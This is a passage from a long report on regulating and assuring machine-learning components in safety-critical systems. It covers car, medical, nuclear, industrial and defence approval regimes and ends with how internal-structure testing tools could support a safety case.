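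All six of the FAA's characteristics can be measured from inputs and outputs alone. Internal evidence could support the sensitivity characteristic, for example with a proof that small changes to an image never hide a sign. Internal evidence fits less well under behaviour because of how the FAA defines that term. If a network ignores any No Entry sign with a yellow sticker on it, and the ODD does not exclude those signs, the response counts as "intended" behaviour. It would be an error, but too rare in the test data to affect the expected error much. However, the weights are part of the finished model, so an agency evaluating the model has good reason to consider inspecting them.

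The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security, so it will be of little help against deliberate attacks, such as a sticker placed to mislead a machine learning component. The committee is drafting a separate report on information security.

Keeping learned components out of levels A and B also postpones the problem of structural coverage. The existing software standard has its strictest coverage requirements at those levels, and there is no accepted equivalent for neural networks. A test of a network's internal structure that reliably found faults would be most valuable at those levels, where it could support an argument for lifting the ban.

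## Approval in cars, medical devices and nuclear plants

Aviation authorities keep learned components out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and nuclear regulators take a similar view. Approval has gone further in cars and medicine. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI.

| Sector | Who decides | Main evidence | When the model changes |
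|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars under the new UN regulation | A national approval authority | An audited safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | The manufacturer reassesses the car, and the authority extends the approval if the change affects it |
| Medical devices in the United States | The FDA | Usually a comparison with a device already on the market | A significant change needs a new application, unless the FDA authorised a plan for it in advance |
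| Nuclear plants in Canada, the UK and the US | The national nuclear regulator | The operator's demonstration that the plant stays safe if the AI fails | The operator follows the change process set for that application |

### Three standards for one missed stop sign

A car might drive through a stop sign because a memory fault has corrupted the detector's weights, or because the network can't recognise the sign in fog even though the electronics are working correctly.

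ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults. Developers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These grades determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest (in aviation, A is). ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by fog. Developers search for conditions in which a fault-free function is still unsafe, improve the function or restrict its use, and argue that few such conditions remain undiscovered. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) points out that ISO 21448 has an annex on machine learning.

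Some failures of learned components fit neither standard neatly. If labellers overlooked every half-hidden sign in the training images, the network performs poorly because of a mistake in development, even though nothing in the car is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both the poor performance and the development mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists its concerns as insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a vendor's guide, explains that data sets become safety artefacts, which developers have to specify, justify and control. Developers would then at least have to justify the labelling instructions.

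ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers build an argument that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO says the document covers the principles of machine learning but does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. A team that wants to use an examination of a network's activations as safety evidence will therefore have to make most of the case for it themselves. The document is likely to change. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for two new parts, one on concepts and one on general requirements.

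UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. It requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, including common mistakes in reasoning. The list should help developers catch hazards they would otherwise forget, but not hazards that it also omits. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum mileage, but it does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. One example would be the number of misses recorded each year by the quarry truck's backup. An independent assessor checks the whole case.

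### Driverless cars under UN and UK rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country has to implement the second text through its own rule-making, so the UN's adoption of it did not change American law.

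Under the rules summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and write a safety case for the entire driving task. They must also monitor the vehicle after it goes on sale and report problems. Auditors check the management system, and simulators have to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

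Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces his account. This choice makes sense, because if every car had to pass the same 50 scenarios, developers could train their networks on those 50. But the approval authority now has to judge an argument, and the Nimrod case shows how badly such judgement can fail. Countries that apply the approval regulation also generally accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

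The draft regulation that a UN working party adopted in January required an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but accident statistics cover all drivers, so nobody has measured the crash rate of careful ones.

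One solution is to define the driver mathematically. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the car is closing on an obstacle at 10 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts. Engineers can calculate which collisions this driver would avoid and require the system to avoid them too. This works when another car cuts in, but no comparable formula exists for how a careful driver interprets a police officer's gesture.

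Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has similar wording, setting the level of safety by reference to "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. A self-driving car will need authorisation as well as ordinary vehicle approval, and the authorised company will be legally responsible for how the car drives. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

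Software updates are a weak point in vehicle type approval, because an approved car may later run a different neural network. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for deciding whether an update affects an approval. Because retraining can change behaviour it was not meant to affect, the manufacturer of a learned component has to repeat even tests that seem unrelated to the change.

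### Updating a medical device

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. Clearance is much quicker when a similar product exists, but small losses in performance can add up if each device is compared only with the one before it. If each of five generations were allowed to detect one percentage point fewer cases than the last, the fifth would be five points worse than the original.

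A manufacturer that significantly changes its device normally has to apply again. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its application, so that the FDA authorises the planned changes along with the device. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. National Law Review reports that the agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The final title refers to AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers this the most noteworthy change.

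A hypothetical device flags brain scans with signs of bleeding so that a radiologist looks at them first. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the network on scans from new makes of scanner. Before each release, the manufacturer must test the network on 500 scans with bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. The plan sets a separate limit for false alarms.

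The manufacturer retrains the network, which now finds 470 of the 500 bleeds, or 94%, and the interval starts at about 92%. If the false alarm rate is also within its limit, the manufacturer can release the update, revise the instructions and keep the records without a new application. If the network had found only 455 bleeds, the interval would have started at about 88%, and the manufacturer could not have released the update under the plan.

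The manufacturer then decides that the same network is good enough to file scans as normal when it detects no bleeding, without a radiologist checking them. The network's weights are unchanged, but the device now has a different purpose. A missed bleed, which previously meant a delay, could now mean that nobody looks at the scan. This change is outside the plan and needs a new application.

The plan is a sensible compromise because it fixes the pass mark before anyone sees the result. But the 500 scans become less informative each time the manufacturer reuses them, so a good plan would specify when to collect new ones.

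### What clearance has been based on

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The manufacturers of 126 devices had reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on data that hospitals have already collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and 59 gave no sample size. The median sample size in the others was 300 patients or scans. By the zero-failure rule, an error rate as high as 1% would still be possible even after a perfect score on 300 cases.

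A public summary can omit evidence that the FDA saw, so these figures probably understate how much there was. They are still worrying, because a network tested at one hospital may have learned something specific to that hospital's scanner.

Recalls give some idea of how devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. An American recall can be a software correction rather than a withdrawal, and the letter does not count injuries. Most recalled devices had no clinical trial behind them, but neither did most AI devices that were never recalled. The early timing of many recalls is more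 informative, and suggests that better testing before authorisation could have found at least some of the problems.

### Nuclear plants and the consequences of failure

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no requirements and is not formal guidance, and one country's acceptance of a system does not bind the others. The paper divides uses of AI into four regions. The examples below for the first two regions are invented, and the others are the regulators' own.

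| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Role of people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | People decide, with help from the AI | Searching old maintenance reports |
| 2 | Little or none | The AI acts with little or no human involvement | Adjusting the heating in an office block |
| 3 | Could be significant | People can check the output before using it | Helping to design or maintain a safety system |
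| 4 | Could be significant | People may not have time to check | Optimising control and protection algorithms |

In region 4, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failure. The regulators write that some consequences may be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify. They accept that future verification methods could change this, if those methods are clearly shown to work.

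An AI system can affect nuclear safety even when its use seems harmless. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can trip the reactor and place a demand on its protection system. If these trips rise from one a year to three, and the protection system still fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected time between these failures falls from 10,000 years to about 3,300.

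CNSC, ONR and NRC also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is too broad for a network with plenty of realistic test data, but nearly true for reactor protection. Under the zero-failure rule, a plant that trips once a year would need about 30,000 years without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

The regulators mainly look to the surrounding system for safety. A conventional device can restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, much as the quarry truck's monitor limits what its network can do. They are less confident about human backups. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they rely on and notice when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a network. If the network is usually right, they may stop checking it.

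Nuclear regulators are more willing to accept AI where it removes people from danger. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box reduces the operators' dose, and the risk that it damages the containment may be negligible by comparison. British regulators considered a robotic glove box in a pilot "sandbox" in 2023, along with a system to help judge the condition of plant structures. In a sandbox, regulators and developers discuss how they could justify a proposed use, but the regulators do not approve it. This helps both sides find the difficult questions early, but it produces no evidence about failure rates.

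Continual retraining fits poorly with nuclear practice because earlier test results may no longer apply to the retrained model. According to the joint paper, there should be a predetermined process for controlling changes and notifying the regulator, even for an autonomous system with little effect on safety.

### Classes of AI in industrial safety

Nuclear instrumentation standards derive partly from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers how to use AI with IEC 61508 and related standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces its full text unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the document is a technical report, so it offers developers guidance but is not binding.

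The report first asks what the AI does. The last column applies its usage levels to the industrial oven.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the oven |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-related system | A camera network cuts the heater when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions | A network checks the door switch for wear |
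| B1, B2 | Helps only with development; in B1, the resulting function can make automated decisions | A model helps engineers design the cut-out |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network sets the heating schedule, which changes how often the cut-out has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it | A network forecasts orders |

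The nuclear regulators' turbine adviser would be at level C, because it changes the number of demands on a safety system. Only level D allows a model to continue learning in service.

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can use additional methods to reduce the risk enough. No known methods would do this for Class III, so the report gives no way to use it at any level except D. One component can contain technology from several classes. In the oven's hand detector, the software library that runs the network could be Class I, while the trained model would be Class II or III.

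Much depends on whether a model falls in Class II or Class III, but the report gives no measurable test for deciding, so two assessors could reasonably classify the same hand detector differently. The report is also inconsistent, as one clause states that Class III lacks suitable methods, while a later one suggests that statistical evaluation could help to justify both classes.

The report discusses a model's internals more directly than the other documents here. It describes two ways to verify a model learned from data. Developers can analyse the model itself to extract knowledge that people understand, or they can rely on evidence about how they built and tested it. Analysing the model is generally harder, but if developers could fully explain its behaviour, they could in theory treat it as Class I. The report also suggests monitors that read activations and refers readers to ISO/IEC TR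 29119-11 for ways to test a network's internal structure.

It cautions that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify its behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers could invalidate the explanation. The two small braking networks described earlier, for example, have identical obstacle and sticker units and differ only in the final step.

A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow the report. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI adds that the series will consider how security threats can affect safety. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026). The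 examples may be the most useful part if they show assessors where to draw the line between Classes II and III.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use relevant, sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias
- write technical documentation and make the system record events automatically
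- give users adequate instructions and allow for human oversight
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act does not set a numerical threshold for "appropriate", so providers still need a calculation like the one for the quarry truck to decide how many misses are acceptable.

An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, National Law Review reports. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Cars are an exception because the Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle legislation, which has to take the Act's own into account.

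A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the brain-scan device's manufacturer could probably use much the same plan in Europe as in the United States.

The Act also lets an independent assessment body make a reasoned request for access to a medical device's trained model, including its relevant parameters, if the body has no other reasonable way to establish that the device complies. The Act does not specify what assessors should do with the parameters.

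## Approval in defence

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, though it applies if a supplier sells the same product for civil use. Defence ministries therefore set most of their own rules for machine learning components, and they face problems that civil regulators mostly do not.

### How defence differs from civil sectors

The UK Ministry of Defence buys and operates equipment, and regulates its safety through the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the ministry. The people who judge a safety case therefore work for the same organisation as the people who want the equipment, as they did when the ministry accepted the Nimrod's safety case. EASA, by contrast, does not buy or fly the aircraft it approves.

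Opponents also manipulate the inputs to machine learning components. Suppose an armoured vehicle uses a neural network to pick out enemy vehicles in camera images for the gunner. The enemy will hide its tanks under netting, put decoys in fields and, if it captures a copy of the network, test disguises against it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that adversaries and field conditions can undermine assurance arguments that rest on testing alone.

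Defence data are scarce or secret. If a ministry has 40 independent photographs of the enemy's newest tank and the network recognises the tank in all of them, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the network misses the tank less than about 7% of the time. The photographs may also be too secret to show to the company that trains the network.

Withholding a system also carries risk. For example, soldiers without a detection aid may fail to notice a tank that is about to fire at them. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) lists unintended harm, harm that the operators intend, and harm from a threat that nobody stops among the risks of a defence system. Engineers can treat unintended harm much as they do in civil work. Reducing intended harm in the same way would defeat the system's purpose, so the paper leaves it to military decisions under the law of armed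 conflict. The system exists to prevent harm from threats that would otherwise go unstopped, but that risk is extremely hard to calculate.

### Safety, law and ethics

A military AI system may need three separate approvals.

| Process | Question | Possible reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the system cause harm that nobody intends? | The aid often labels friendly vehicles as hostile |
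| Weapons-law review | Would international law prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances? | Operators cannot direct the weapon at a specific military target |
| Ethics approval | Does the use meet the ministry's ethical principles? | The gunner has no practical way to disagree with the aid |

A system can pass one of these and fail another. A missile that reliably kills the people its operators choose could be safe in the engineering sense but illegal. Software that sorts job applications is not a weapon and is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could discriminate, so the British Ministry of Defence's ethics process covers it.

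Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including the UK, to review the legality of new weapons. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires such reviews.

Officials at Britain's Ministry of Defence rate the likelihood and impact of each AI use's ethical risks to decide who must give ethics approval. Uses rated critical or severe go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to a minister. Those rated major need approval at a defence-wide level, and decisions on lower-rated uses usually stay within the organisation responsible. The rating assumes that all safeguards are in place and working as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards could avoid senior scrutiny.

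### What JSP 936 requires

These approval levels come from the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936 Part 1. It applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defence need, from target recognition to personnel software. Its "must" requirements are compulsory, while "should" marks recommended good practice that teams are expected to follow as far as possible.

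| What the ministry expects | Force |
|---|---|
| Keep training, test and verification data separate, and record where the data came from | Must |
| Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Should |
| Test across the ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | Must |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD | Must |
| After an update, test both old and new behaviour | Must |
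| Give evidence that the testing was sufficient | Should |
| Monitor the AI's performance and environment in use | Must |

JSP 936 works alongside two older documents. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for a whole system, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of its software and other programmable parts. The ministry notes that 00-055 addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI. According to Braun and colleagues, 00-056 centres on the ALARP principle, which requires developers to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. For the armoured vehicle, 00-056 would cover the overall risk of firing on friendly troops, including how the gun, the crew and their procedures contribute to it, and 00-055 would cover the network's contribution.

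The ministry acknowledges in JSP 936 that traceability is often lost in both directions at the low-level requirements of a learned component. As with the oven's hand detector, this makes it hard to ensure that the component meets the wider system's requirements for it. For systems with major or higher risk, the ministry wants a recorded and agreed argument for choosing AI over other approaches.

In place of the missing requirements, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For the tank detector, they might specify how many images they need of each tank at each distance, and explain why their training method should learn from those images. This is a sensible substitute, but the same plan can produce different networks, so developers still have to test the one they deliver.

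The duty to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD is harder to meet, because there is no limit to what lies outside it. Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry limits similar duties to inputs or departures that developers could reasonably expect. For a network trained on desert images, these would probably include snow and deliberate camouflage. The developers also have to decide what counts as safe behaviour. The aid could stop labelling vehicles and warn the gunner, but a missile-warning system cannot do the same. The ministry therefore asks developers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning it keeps working after a failure.

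Paragraph 173 covers evidence that the testing was sufficient, for which the ministry's examples include coverage of the ODD, coverage of the requirements, performance figures and "internal algorithm/model structural coverage". Defence ministries rarely name structural coverage of a model in a policy on AI, but the paragraph only uses "should", and structural coverage is one example among several. The ministry doesn't specify a measure or a pass mark. A developer could report 100% neuron coverage, which sometimes takes only a few inputs, or could omit structural coverage and explain why other evidence is enough.

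The strongest rule, near the end, is that AI must not be adopted if its "assurance risk" is too great. The ministry says this risk arises when imprecise requirements, lost traceability, complexity or unpredictable behaviour make the assurance process itself unreliable. The rule is useful because it allows refusal even when nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. But the ministry gives no threshold, so much depends on whether the person applying the rule is free to refuse a system that others are waiting for.

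### From policy to practice

In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

The ministry promises to review Part 1 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. It does not appear to have published a revised edition before then. Part 2, the guidance on how to comply, was due in 2024. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page accompanying a set of military AI ethics cards, the Part 2 toolkit for ethical risk assessment was not publicly available. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a partial substitute, the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the ministry's Defence AI Centre published in 2026. The handbook offers templates, checklists and a map of assurance activities, but its legal and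 ethical material was still in development when he wrote.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports progress in the directive's first year. Seventeen organisations, including the Army, the Navy and the nuclear weapons company AWE, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers oversee governance and submit an annual statement with auditable evidence, but they do not test or certify systems. The ministry says implementation is at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the organisations named a shortage of suitably qualified people as the greatest difficulty. The work of turning policy into instructions for particular uses was also unfinished.

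This is the ministry's summary of its own organisations' statements, and it does not include the number of systems they rejected or restricted, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule against adoption has ever stopped any. Independent accounts are less positive. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, and some interviewees called defence's AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said that people see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI.

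### Suppliers and secrecy

In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard said that AI from outside suppliers has to meet the same standards as AI that the ministry develops itself. This can be difficult to enforce because the ministry may be unable to share its data or explain exactly how it will use the AI, and the supplier may want to protect its weights, training data and methods.

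JSP 936 requires suppliers to provide a compelling argument that any third-party software they use has not undermined confidence in the AI. It also requires the origin of all training and test data to be documented, partly to guard against vulnerabilities inserted by an adversary. These requirements matter because detectors cannot reliably find every backdoor afterwards, as the TrojAI programme found. But the ministry only recommends considering access to data, algorithms and models in contracts. If a project team does not negotiate access, its assessors may be able to test only inputs and outputs.

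Secrecy also limits who can check the work. A model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as that data, so an outside assessor needs clearance and suitable computers. Karner and colleagues report that defence organisations find it hard to explain their needs to outside firms. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, had earlier warned of opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing for AI bought for national security.

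*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a study of civil systems, suggests dividing an assurance case into modules and hiding the contents of a supplier's module to protect the supplier's secrets. For example, a vehicle manufacturer would see the claim "the network misses at most 2% of tanks in daylight" but not the supplier's evidence for it. This could work if an independent assessor with access to both companies' modules checked the evidence, since the manufacturer would otherwise have to take the claim on trust.

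Suppliers may also restrict how customers use their models. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how these restrictions can conflict with operational need. A safety case that depends on a rented model should therefore cover the possibility that the supplier withdraws or changes the model.

### The same aid under two kinds of control

The main American system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how much control it has and how bad a failure could be. The table lists the standard's five software control categories and the level of rigour (the safety work required) for each when a failure could kill someone.

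| Category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no opportunity for safe intervention | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | As for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
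| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and provides no safety information | None specific to safety |

In one version of the armoured vehicle, the network draws a box around each suspected enemy vehicle. The gunner checks the suspected vehicle with a separate thermal sight and a radio that identifies friendly vehicles, then decides whether to fire. This is probably category 3. In the other version, the gun fires at anything the network labels as hostile, too quickly for anyone to stop it. This is category 1, even though the network's weights are the same in both versions.

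Moving from category 3 to category 1 adds an analysis of the code. This is a substantial extra check for ordinary software, but it reveals almost nothing about which vehicles a neural network will mistake for tanks, so the danger increases much more than the evidence does.

Suppose the network labels 1% of friendly vehicles as hostile. If the gunner catches 95% of these errors, the vehicle will fire on one friendly vehicle in 2,000. If the gunner has come to trust the boxes and catches only half, the figure is one in 200. In automatic mode it is one in 100. The category 3 classification therefore depends on the gunner checking the labels independently in practice. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a related point from Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that inaccurate advice from decision-support systems causes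 harm only when someone accepts and acts on it. Blanchard concluded that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the advice.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that does not complete the required work can still proceed if an official with the appropriate authority accepts the risk. The programme would first have to record the software's contribution to that risk as "high" for the automatic version and "serious" for the version with a gunner.

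### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The automatic version of the vehicle meets this definition, but the version with a gunner is semi-autonomous because a person selects each target.

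Both versions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon realistically against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. After a change, developers repeat earlier tests to check that the weapon's safety features still work.

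Three senior officials would normally also have to review the automatic version before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend vehicles or bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises the directive because it doesn't define which model updates are "substantial" enough to require revalidation, or specify how often developers should re-evaluate retrained models. This is a serious omission for neural networks. The X-62A's engineers retrained their agents daily, and a weapon that changed that often would need either very fast tests or a rule about which changes require new tests.

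### American policy since 2025

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024 the office published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to challenge the results.

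In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put more emphasis on speed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system does not behave entirely as people intend. He wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law.

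The remaining rules may not reach the people who need them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used several scenarios, including an AI system for targeting, to examine how the department buys software. Policy often included controls for AI, but the guidance that programmes follow did not consistently include them. Officials who do not already know what to ask for are more likely to accept the contractor's approach.

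### NATO

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to complete it that year. Britain's Ministry of Defence still described it as in development in November 2024. A common standard would help allies trust one another's systems, but they also need to share evidence. A certificate based on desert trials would be weak evidence of how well a tank detector works in a Norwegian winter, and the receiving country might not be allowed to see the test images.

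### Faster fielding or stricter proof

The best argument for speed is that enemies will not wait for a safety case to be finished. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and other leaders wrote that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage. They announced a taskforce to field AI quickly, including for swarms of uncrewed systems. Members of the ministry's ethics panel had already asked for more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI.

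Slow purchasing also delays deployment without necessarily producing better evidence. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that since April 2026 the ministry has bought software and AI through a three-month purchasing route. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns American defence, argues that clear and consistent assurance requirements would speed up fielding, because uncertainty about them causes some of the delay.

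Those who want stricter proof can point out that an urgent need does not make a network more accurate. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the usual assessments of military technology's readiness miss critical features of AI. Systems that plan and act through many steps are even harder to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions that are harder to rely on with such systems, including that their behaviour is repeatable and that old test results remain valid. Braun and colleagues add that the people a defence system puts at risk may not be those who decide to use it.

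The two sides could at least argue over the same calculation. Suppose an air-defence battery uses a network to identify attacking drones near a power station. An undefended attack would injure four people on average. The battery stops three attacks in four, but its falling debris injures one person per five attacks on average, so it prevents a net 2.8 injuries per attack. It also injures one person every two years by firing at harmless aircraft. The battery therefore reduces injuries overall only if attacks happen more often than about once every five and a half years.

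This battery would be easy to justify in wartime but would do more harm than good in a long peace. The threat estimate therefore matters as much as the network's error rate, but it is probably secret and may come from people who want the battery, so an assessor outside the programme should check it. The approval should also state the threat it assumes and expire when that threat recedes. Until better evidence is available, the ministry could keep the battery on manual control in peacetime and allow automatic fire only during an attack. JSP 936 already requires measures that constrain an AI system's behaviour, which can include limits on where and when it operates and what it may do.

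## What an internal-structure testing tool could add to a safety case

A ministry needs better evidence about the network before it lets the air-defence battery fire automatically in peacetime, and a tool that reads the network's weights and activations could supply some of it. Each result from the tool should support one specific claim in the safety case, as the cut-out test did in the oven's safety case. A vague claim such as "an inspection found the network trustworthy" would encourage people to rely on the tool for things it never examined.

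### Four uses and their limits

The table describes four ways to use such a tool on the quarry truck's obstacle detector.

| Use | Input | Output | Claim it supports | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps in the tests | The network, its training images and its test images | Internal patterns that occur in training but in no test | The tests exercised every pattern on an agreed list | The network is right whenever those patterns occur, or has no other behaviour |
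| Searching for defects | The network, ordinary images and a description of the kind of defect | A suspected trigger or fault, or a clean result | A search with a measured detection rate found no defect of this kind in this version | The network has no defects |
| Comparing versions | The approved network, the retrained or compressed one, and a shared set of images | The images on which outputs or activations differ most | On these images, the versions differ by no more than a stated amount | The approved version's evidence applies to the new one |
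| Choosing signals for a monitor | Activations from known failures and from ordinary operation | A few activations to watch, with thresholds | The signals gave warning of a stated share of failures that the tool had not used to choose them | The monitor will catch new kinds of failure |

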